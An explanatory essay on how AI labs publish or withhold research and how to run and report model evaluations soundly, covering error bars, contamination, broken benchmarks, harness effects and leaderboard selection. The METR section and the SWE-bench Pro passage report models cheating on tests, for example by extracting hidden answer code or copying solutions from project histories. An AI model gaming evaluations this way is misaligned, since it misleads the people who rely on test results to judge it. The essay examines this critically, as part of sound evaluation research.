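# Responsible research in AI labs: scientific standards, publication rules and the case for withholding results

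## What AI labs promise about how they do research

Companies that develop artificial intelligence publish statements about how carefully they experiment, what they will share and what they will withhold. The best-known statements come from four companies. Google, which owns the laboratory Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, makes the Llama and Muse models. Most advances in AI now come from private firms rather than universities, so what these four disclose largely determines what everyone else knows about the technology.

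All four labs say they act responsibly, but Google concedes in *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* that there is no widely accepted definition of AI responsibility. Google's own definition includes both reducing risks and helping to improve people's lives. By that definition, launching a useful product is itself a responsible act, so the word alone rules out very little, and any firmer limits have to come from the labs' specific promises.

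### The basic terms

Capability research is research that mainly enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same with less money or computing power. An example is a training method that produces an equally good model with half the chips. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect when they do not. An example is a test that detects when a model flatters users instead of correcting them.

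Some work is plainly both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. The method makes models better behaved and also more valuable as products. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges that people in the field often argue over whether it "really" was safety research. (Anthropic's answer is yes.)

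Publication means making a result public, usually in a paper and sometimes with the code. In 2017, Google researchers published a description of the transformer, the design that today's large language models are based on. Release means giving people outside the lab access to a model. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for its own safety research at first, and released it later.

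The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Most customers of AI companies never get the weights and instead send questions to a model on the company's computers and receive answers. Meta, by contrast, released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 so that outside developers could download and change them. Releasing the weights still leaves much undisclosed. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, distinguishes models with open weights from Ai2's own "fully open" releases, which also include the training data and code.

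A company can publish a paper but keep the model private, sell access to a model without publishing how it works, or release the weights without disclosing the data. Much of the confusion over which lab is "open" comes from treating these kinds of openness as one.

### Google: excellence moves to another heading

In 2018 Google published seven principles for its work on AI and called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The sixth was "Uphold high standards of scientific excellence". Under it, Google tied innovation to the scientific method and to "open inquiry, intellectual rigor, integrity, and collaboration". Google said it aspired to excellence, which commits it to trying. It made a firmer commitment to share knowledge by publishing educational materials, best practices and research, but said it would do so "responsibly", and Google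 decides what that means.

Google replaced its seven principles on 4 February 2025. The current text, *Our AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Under bold innovation, Google speaks of advancing the frontier through "rigorous application of the scientific method, rapid iteration, and open inquiry". The section on responsibility covers human oversight, testing, monitoring, privacy and investment in safety research, but not scientific method. The text no longer includes the phrase "scientific excellence", mentions integrity or expressly promises to publish research. Instead, Google offers to share its "learnings" from safety and security work and to make breakthroughs "broadly available", which could mean selling them in a product.

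Google's 2018 principles made scientific rigour a separate duty, at the same level as safety and privacy. The current version presents the scientific method, along with speed, as a way of getting ahead. The change may not mean much, since "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" is still listed under responsibility and covers a good deal of sound practice. But under the 2018 version, a Google researcher who thought a result too weak to announce could cite principle six.

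Google's explanation in *Responsible AI* does not address this change. Google wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. Those reasons relate more obviously to another change, the removal of the list of applications that Google would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The old text is still on Google's developer site for China, where the *AI Responsibility* page shows all seven principles, including scientific excellence.

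### OpenAI: a forecast of less publishing

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its original purpose, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, was to benefit society by making its findings public and royalty-free. OpenAI qualified this in its 2018 Charter. It said it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

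OpenAI's Charter said in 2018 that the company expected to publish less in the future, years before critics accused it of abandoning openness. The Charter deserves some credit for this, since few corporate statements of principle predict that the company will retreat from them. It gave only safety and security concerns as the reason, however, and did not mention commercial rivalry. Elsewhere, the Charter treats competition as a danger. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

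The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but in April 2026 the company's chief executive also set out five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them concerns publishing research. Democratization, the one that sounds closest, is about who gets to use AI and who makes the key decisions about it. The aim is to put very capable systems "in the hands of as many people as possible", which is a promise about releasing systems, and people can use a system every day without learning how OpenAI built it. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that these five principles shape how it builds AI.

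In its Charter, OpenAI expects to publish less for safety reasons, but its newer statement leaves out the subject. Altman also promised transparency about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", yet the statement does not mention this difference. OpenAI could fairly reply that the Charter still stands and nothing has changed. An outsider cannot tell which of the two texts an OpenAI manager would consult when a researcher asks to publish.

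### Anthropic: a stated policy of withholding

Anthropic made the most far-reaching written promises. Its Core Views of March 2023, which remain on its website, divide the company's research into three areas. "Capabilities" research makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, and includes work on making language models more efficient. "Alignment capabilities" research develops new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" studies whether those methods succeed. Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

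Anthropic holds that AI may soon become powerful enough to do catastrophic harm, and that nobody yet knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well. More time to solve this problem is therefore valuable, and publishing an improvement helps every other developer move faster. But the company also holds that serious safety research needs the strongest models, because some dangers and some safety methods appear only at large scale, so it must do capability research itself. It hopes that withholding the results will keep the benefit for safety without speeding up everyone else. Anthropic calls this a balancing act. Critics can object that a company building frontier models speeds up its rivals by competing with them, whatever it publishes, and that others may find the withheld method anyway.

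The policy also depends on how Anthropic classifies its own projects. Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, belongs to the second area. Anthropic says that techniques in that area are often economically valuable. It can therefore publish a method that improves both honesty and sales as safety research. It could also withhold, as capabilities research, a project that an outsider would call safety research. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic classifies projects well, because they do not see the ones it put in the first area. The word "generally" in the policy also leaves room for exceptions.

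### Meta: from open science to some open weights

For years Meta was the firm others were compared with. Joelle Pineau, of its research group FAIR, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's podcast interview *Building Connections Through Open Research* (2024) that "we adhere strongly to open science principles". She said this meant publishing the work and sharing models and code.

A year later, however, in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that AI more capable than people would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. By April 2026 Meta had done so, planning to open versions of its next models but keep some of the largest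 proprietary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Meta partly returned to openness in August 2026, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta also planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. In an essay published alongside the release, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called it "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. He did not promise to open every model; Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would resume releasing *some* open-source models.

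Meta now offers something narrower than Pineau described. Open weights let developers use and modify a model, but open science would also let researchers find out how Meta made it. Muse Glimmer illustrates the gap because Meta trained it by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and the larger model was proprietary. On FAIR's web page, Meta ties the group's goal to "the potential of future Meta products".

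### Which promises an outsider could check

A promise is checkable if someone with no access to the company could name an observation that would show it was broken. Some of the labs' promises are easy to check. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. In its first Risk Report under the current version of that policy, Anthropic says that it publishes a system card (a document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) with each model release, and that it expects to issue a risk report every three to six months. Anyone can check both by looking at publication dates. Other promises are only partly checkable. OpenAI (2025) reported that a committee of its board has the authority to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. Outsiders can confirm that the committee exists, but they would probably not find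 out if it never objected.

| Promise or stated practice | Company | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| A system card with each model release | Anthropic | A model on sale without a card |
| A risk report every three to six months | Anthropic | The dates of the reports |
| Open weights for Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta, according to Nolan | A file to download |
| Transparency when principles change | OpenAI, in the words of Altman | Old and new texts side by side, though the reasons for a change are harder to verify |
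| A board committee that can delay a release | OpenAI | The committee's existence, but its decisions only if OpenAI discloses them |
| Generally not publishing capability research | Anthropic | A capability paper, which "generally" would excuse |
| Benefits that substantially outweigh foreseeable risks | Google | Nothing, unless Google shows its assessment |
| Thoughtfulness about demonstrating new capabilities | Anthropic | Nothing |
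| High standards of scientific excellence | Google, 2018 | Nothing in the promise itself, only the quality of particular papers |

The checkable promises are mostly about paperwork. A lab can publish every card on time even if the experiments in them are poor, and a lab that promises nothing may do excellent science. Outsiders can't hold a company to the promises in the bottom rows, but a researcher who works there can quote them in an argument with a manager.

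Google's yearly accounts show what a firm offers when it wants people to believe the vaguer kind. Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, present the latest one and call the AI Principles "north star standards that guide" research, products and business decisions. (In 2018 the standards were to "actively govern" research. A star is easier to live with than a governor.)

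Most of the evidence in Google's *Progress Report* (2026) concerns how the company tests and reviews its models. Google reports that its content red team, specialists who attack the company's own models to find out how people might misuse them, ran more than 350 exercises in 2025. It also says that Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode independently assessed Gemini 3, then its newest model, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access. The report describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and refers to a separate published report on why Google judged Gemini 3 safe to deploy.

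This is useful because outsiders can ask the named evaluators what they did and can criticize a published safety argument. But the figure of 350 measures effort, and Google does not say how many serious flaws those exercises found or how many it fixed before launch. It also mentions no launch that a review refused or delayed. If a forum approves every model, the models may be well prepared or the review may be a formality, and readers cannot tell which from the report. Google also gives the outside evaluators' verdict in its own words, stating that their scrutiny "validates" its adherence to its safety practices. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) likewise offered training courses, review structures and executive accountability as proof.

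The 2026 report gives better evidence in one passage, about a Google model that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The company cites a 2016 study in the medical journal *JAMA* that confirmed the model's accuracy, followed by a check against past cases, a large prospective study (one that follows patients over time) in India and Thailand, and a CE mark, the European certification for medical devices. Other scientists could read and dispute the study, and regulators could have refused to certify the model. The evidence offered for Gemini 3 falls far short of that standard, partly because general-purpose models had no comparable regulator or settled test.

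### How openness narrowed

Secrecy is normal in the technology industry, but for about a decade AI research was an exception. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) describes how large firms lured academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Researchers got computing power that no university could afford and kept their standing among colleagues, while the firms benefited because the papers reached the universities that trained their next recruits.

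After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, this research became a business that companies competed over. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4, then its strongest model, but left out the architecture (the model's internal design, including its size), the data and the training method. By early 2024, Albergotti found, leading firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. When he asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Google was already sharing little about the inner workings of Gemini, and Meta was the only leading firm holding out against this secrecy. In 2025 Google put some of Google DeepMind's papers under embargo.

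The number of papers a company publishes is a bad guide to how open it is, because it can publish many and still withhold what other researchers most want to know. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Albergotti that large technology companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work.

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for its omissions. The same two reasons recur in nearly every later dispute about withheld research, and they are easy to confuse because withholding a result serves both. Anthropic, for example, said in Core Views that it withheld capability research to avoid speeding up the field. Eleven months later, Albergotti reported that the company held back such findings "for competitive purposes", while remaining committed to publishing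 all of its safety research. That is his paraphrase, and he may have supplied the motive himself, though both accounts could also be true.

Safety and competition need separate tests as reasons for withholding a detail, because they involve claims about different people. A lab that cites safety is claiming that somebody would use the detail to do harm, or that publishing it would make the whole field move faster than its precautions. Readers can then ask what the detail would let someone do that they could not do before, and whether it is available elsewhere. If the reason is competition, the lab is claiming that a rival would profit. That may well be true, and companies are entitled to trade secrets, but it gives the public no reason to welcome the secrecy, and the lab should not describe the decision as a safety measure.

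The timing of a disclosure mostly fails to show whether a lab withheld a result for safety or for commercial advantage. Once rivals have caught up, a secret has no commercial value and publishing it no longer speeds anyone up, so both motives predict disclosure at the same moment. Cases where the two motives would lead to different decisions are better evidence. A company acting for safety will sometimes give up money, as Anthropic says it did when it kept Claude off the market in 2022 and began to release it only after the gap to publicly available models had shrunk. A company thinking only of competition would have sold Claude while it was ahead. This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns the release of a model rather than the publication of a method, but it is the right sort of evidence.

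## Running an AI experiment and reporting it soundly

Before a lab decides whether to publish a result, it has to find out whether the result is real. Most experiments on language models end in a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A team changes something in the training, runs the old and new models on the benchmark and compares their scores. The comparison is easy to get wrong, usually without fraud, because people check a disappointing score more carefully than a pleasing one.

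### Settling the claim before the run

A sound experiment starts with a written statement of which model should beat which, on what test and by how much, and what result would count against the idea. A team that leaves this until after the experiment can nearly always find some test on which its model came first.

Miller (2024), who wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals* at Anthropic, shows that researchers need to name the smallest difference worth detecting before they can work out how many questions a test needs. In his example, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three percentage points, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about 969 questions, while HumanEval, a popular coding test, has 164.

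The team also has to decide in advance how to score results, as a case from June 2026 shows. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate therefore depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

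| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR had few very long tasks to begin with, and once it excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the longest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

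METR handled this well. Under its standard rule it could have published only the 11.3-hour figure, but it gave all three and said it considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, and said this judgment rested on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post.

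### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A claim usually concerns a broad property, such as reasoning or safety, while a test consists of particular tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a score on those tasks is evidence about that property. The GSM8K test, for instance, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of grade-school word problems and counts a response as correct only if the final answer matches exactly. A high score shows that a model can solve these problems, but a separate argument is needed to show that it can reason mathematically in general.

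Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark designers supply that argument. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, the most recent published in 2024, and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested ("harmlessness" is a typical case). Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. More than a quarter used questions chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain, which can distort a score in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that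 bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score does not predict how well it handles large numbers.

These percentages are approximate, because a single expert judged most of the papers, and where two experts judged the same one, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also covers academic papers rather than the launch announcements in which labs report their scores. Even so, if about half of the people who design these tests offer no evidence of validity, a lab that quotes a score cannot assume that the test is valid.

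### A fair baseline and an unseen test

The baseline is whatever a new model or method has to beat, and researchers should put as much effort into tuning it as they put into the new one. Suppose a team tries 50 settings for its own training method but runs the old method once, with settings copied from another paper. The new method may do better only because the team searched harder for good settings. The team should give both methods the same number of attempts, the same computing power and the same software, and report what each received. Few researchers enjoy improving a baseline they hope to beat, so readers should look for evidence that the team tuned it.

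The next step is to keep the test out of the training data. Labs train models on text from the web, which often includes published test questions and solutions. A model that has seen them may recall the answers instead of working them out, a problem called contamination. Test designers can keep their questions private or mark the files with "canary strings", unique codes that help developers find and remove the files before training.

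SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability for about 18 months, failed partly for this reason. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 and gave it up in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

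OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 rounds. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the human programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

OpenAI also audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some hidden tests required a function whose name the task description never mentioned. The percentage applies only to these difficult problems, but that is still about 82 of the full 500. A model with no prior knowledge of the answers would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. Because OpenAI chose problems its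 own model had failed, the audit could catch tests that were too strict but would mostly have missed tests that were too lenient.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human judgment rated 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers rated 34.1% as broken. An earlier independent audit of the whole set, reported in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the unsolvable share at 15 to 24%. The estimates differ because people disagree about when a task is too vague to solve.

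The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the test. Lenient marking could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

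OpenAI deserves credit for retracting in public, but for several months developers had followed its advice to compare models on a test that nobody had checked properly.

### How much of a score is noise

Even a clean, valid test gives a slightly different score each time. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The basic calculation takes one line. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, then

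standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% plus or minus about 3.5 points.

The calculation treats the 500 questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. The error bar indicates how much the score might change with another sample of 500. It does not cover contamination, faulty marking or a test that measures the wrong thing, so a badly flawed benchmark with many questions will still have a small error bar.

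A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Miller recommends reducing this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In his example, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds in that example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For the same reason, 500 questions asked ten times each still count as a sample of 500, not 5,000.

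Repeated answers show how much one model's output varies. To find out whether a training method works, a team would have to train several models from different random starting points, because a good result from a single run may be due to chance. This is usually too expensive with the largest models, and a team that does only one run should say so. Authors who follow the conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) state which source of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it, and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error.

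#### Paired comparison

Most claims compare two models, and many researchers discard useful information when they make the comparison. Suppose a second model scores 84% on the same 500 questions, four points more than the first. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the gap has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.8 points, so the lead could be luck.

But both models faced the same questions. If the set happened to include many easy ones, both scores rose, and the gap between them hardly changed. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on every question and then calculating the error of those differences:

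standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here *r* is the correlation between the models' scores, which is high when they tend to score low on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin in this example shrinks to about 3.4 points, which is smaller than the four-point lead. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision because it requires no extra runs.

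#### Clustered questions

Benchmark questions often come in groups. DROP, one of the benchmarks in Miller's paper, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text, and a model that misreads a passage may get all the questions about it wrong. The simple formula for the standard error wrongly treats the questions as independent. A clustered standard error adds a term for how strongly scores within the same group are correlated. If the scores in each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single observation.

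In real results from Anthropic's models, this correction roughly tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51, so researchers have to calculate the correction for each test.

Miller illustrates the effect of pairing and clustering with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test of 5,000 questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on the 164 questions of HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages. After both methods are applied, only Galleon's lead exceeds the noise, although it is the smallest of the three.

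### Choosing the best of many attempts

All these formulas assume that the lab reports the model it set out to test. Suppose a team makes 27 variants of a model, all with a true score of 80%, tests each on 500 questions and reports only the highest score. If the noise is independent, that score will on average be about two standard errors, or 3.6 points, too high. The team would report 83.6%, and the usual error bar would just exclude the true score of 80%.

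The inflation is smaller when all the variants answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all 27 scores together, so the inflation from picking the highest comes only from noise that differs between variants. If the variants' scores correlate at *r*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). This reduces it to about 2.5 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.6 points at 0.8. Scores from variants of one model are likely to be closely correlated.

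A lab can avoid the problem by publishing every variant's score, or by choosing the best variant on one set of questions and testing it once on another set.

#### The Leaderboard Illusion

The number 27 comes from a real case involving Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a rating for each model, like a chess rating, and labs advertise their places in the ranking.

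In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing under disguised names. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 launch, 10 from Google, and none from any university. A company could test many variants in private and put only the best on the public ranking.

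The team then tested this by submitting two identical copies of one small model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The team also simulated how much a company could gain from many submissions, but the paper reports the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

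Arena's operators replied that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that they had published this policy in March 2024. They rejected the simulation because its result depends on the assumed spread between variants, which Singh's team had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, an advantage that would fade as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error.

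Arena is right about the simulation, but its point about the identical copies supports its critics. The experiment with those copies showed that noise alone can move a model past four competitors, and a company that may choose among its results can choose the lucky one. The margins in that experiment imply a standard error of roughly 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would initially score about 20 points too high. That is more than Arena's estimate, which assumes more votes per model, but far less than 100 points.

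Small inflations in ratings matter because the top companies are so close. In March 2026 the leading four companies had ratings of 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). An extra 11 points would move the third company into first place.

Arena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the resulting score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. This is a sensible fix for the statistical problem, because the selection does not bias votes cast after it. But it does not make companies reveal the scores of the variants they dropped. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response had not addressed this, and that the hidden scores would help people judge how well companies build models.

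The study has two limits. Several members of the team disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. The team also could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so it showed that Meta had the chance to benefit but not how much it gained.

### The software around the model

Testing a language model requires other software to send it the questions, store its earlier work, run any tools it uses and collect the answers. Researchers call this software the harness, and changing it can affect the results more than changing the model.

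The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored partly on how few moves the player needs. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the company kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it.

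When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the test's organisers ran it on two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies, and 99.9% on one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize published the scores and costs for all six levels of reasoning effort on each harness, so readers can see that scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the other.

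Both figures are legitimate. The higher one is useful to customers, who will use Astra with its memory features switched on, while the lower one is the better basis for comparing companies. OpenAI argues that its preferred settings best match real use, which is fair, but a rival's model would then need a harness adapted with equal care.

Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the older model had earned its score on the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which was still a very large improvement. TNW traced the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted to having made it too.

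Reports need to include costs alongside scores because a lab can often get a better score by paying for a model to think for longer or try more often. These costs are also hard to guess. Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, while a run at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6%.

An outside tester can also check that its own harness works before trusting a new result. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* first reproduced a score that OpenAI had reported for an older model, and it documented the hardware and software. Reproducing a known score cannot fix a test with broken tasks, but it rules out a faulty harness as the explanation for a surprising score.

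### When a company's own model does the marking

Labs increasingly use AI models to judge results, because people are too slow to read everything. Bean and colleagues did this on a small scale when they used a model to screen papers for their review. They first compared its decisions with human ones on a sample of 50, and they published how well it did.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February.

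According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of contribution.

The new index is better than asking employees for their impressions, as Anthropic had done earlier. In a review of one of the company's risk reports, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. The index covers far more work and uses a scale that another organisation, Epoch AI, devised.

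But a second copy of Claude is not an independent judge, because if the model tends to overrate its own contribution, both copies probably share that tendency. A larger sample will not correct it. The boundary between AL3, where Claude does large chunks of a task under close direction, and AL4 also calls for judgment. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so a slightly more generous reading of "supervises" could change the 26% figure substantially. The rise since February is more trustworthy than the 26% figure itself, provided Anthropic used the same judge and the same records for both dates.

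Anthropic could check the 26% figure with little effort by having engineers rate a few hundred tasks without seeing Claude's verdict, then publishing how often they agreed with it. A rival company's model could rate the same sample. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor its key metrics. Until they report, 26% is best read as the company's own estimate.

### Signs of a weak result

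A reader can spot signs of many weak results without access to the lab. None of these signs proves that a claim is false, and honest papers often have one or two.

- **The lead is smaller than the noise.** Dividing 100 by the square root of the number of questions gives a rough margin in percentage points: about 4.5 for 500 questions and 8 for 164. A smaller lead needs a paired comparison to back it up. If the lab does not give the number of questions, even this check is impossible.
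- **The rival's score comes from somewhere else.** It may date from an earlier year, or from a different harness or a lower level of effort. The footnotes usually reveal this.
- **The lab gives only a best score.** Phrases such as "up to" and "best observed" should prompt the question of how many attempts there were.
- **The choice of tests has changed since the last launch.** A lab may have a good reason to drop a test, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, but then it can state the reason.
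- **The questions were public before the lab trained the model,** and the lab reports no search for them in its training data.
- **The score is higher than the test should allow.** When a model passes tasks that reviewers consider impossible, it has probably seen the answers or found a way round the marking.
- **The headline names an ability and the test covers a narrow task.** It helps to replace the word "reasoning" with a description of the actual questions and see whether the claim still sounds impressive.
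- **A model did the marking, and the lab reports no comparison with human judges.** This matters most when the lab also built the model.
- **Nothing went wrong.** A report on dozens of tests that mentions no failed run, no lower score and no doubtful case has probably left some out.

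## Letting outsiders check a lab's claims

Those signs help readers judge only what a lab has chosen to report. Nobody can tell from a launch announcement whether the company dropped a test with embarrassing results, or tested a different version of the model from the one it sells. To find out, someone outside the company has to question the researchers, rerun the work or inspect the lab.

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to other researchers, called referees, before deciding whether to accept it. In independent replication, another team repeats the work. An external evaluator tests a company's model or examines its safety claims. An auditor uses internal records to compare the company's practices with a stated standard.

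| Check | What the outsider works from | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The manuscript and the authors' answers | Conclusions that outrun the evidence, vague methods | Selective reporting, because referees rarely rerun anything |
| Shared code and data | The files themselves | Bugs, unreported settings, test questions in the training data | Runs the authors never shared |
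| Independent replication | The published description | Results that came from luck or from one team's set-up | Anything too expensive to repeat, such as a frontier training run |
| System card | The company's own account | Contradictions, and gaps compared with earlier cards | Tests the company left out |
| External evaluator | The model, plus whatever the company supplies | Failures and weak arguments that staff overlooked | Everything outside the agreed scope |
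| Audit | Internal records and a written standard | Broken rules | Dangers the standard does not cover |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between assessments that check whether a developer ran its own tests properly and those that examine the developer's safety claim by different methods. The first kind would catch a miscalculated score but probably not broken tasks like those in SWE-bench Pro.

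### Peer review and shared code

In 2019 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried to make its papers easier to check. They encouraged authors to submit code, had them complete a checklist about their methods, and invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers. Joelle Pineau and colleagues later reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from just under half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. The programme had no control group, and sharing code was already becoming more common, so the whole rise can't be attributed to it. A link to code also doesn't show that the code runs or produces the published numbers.

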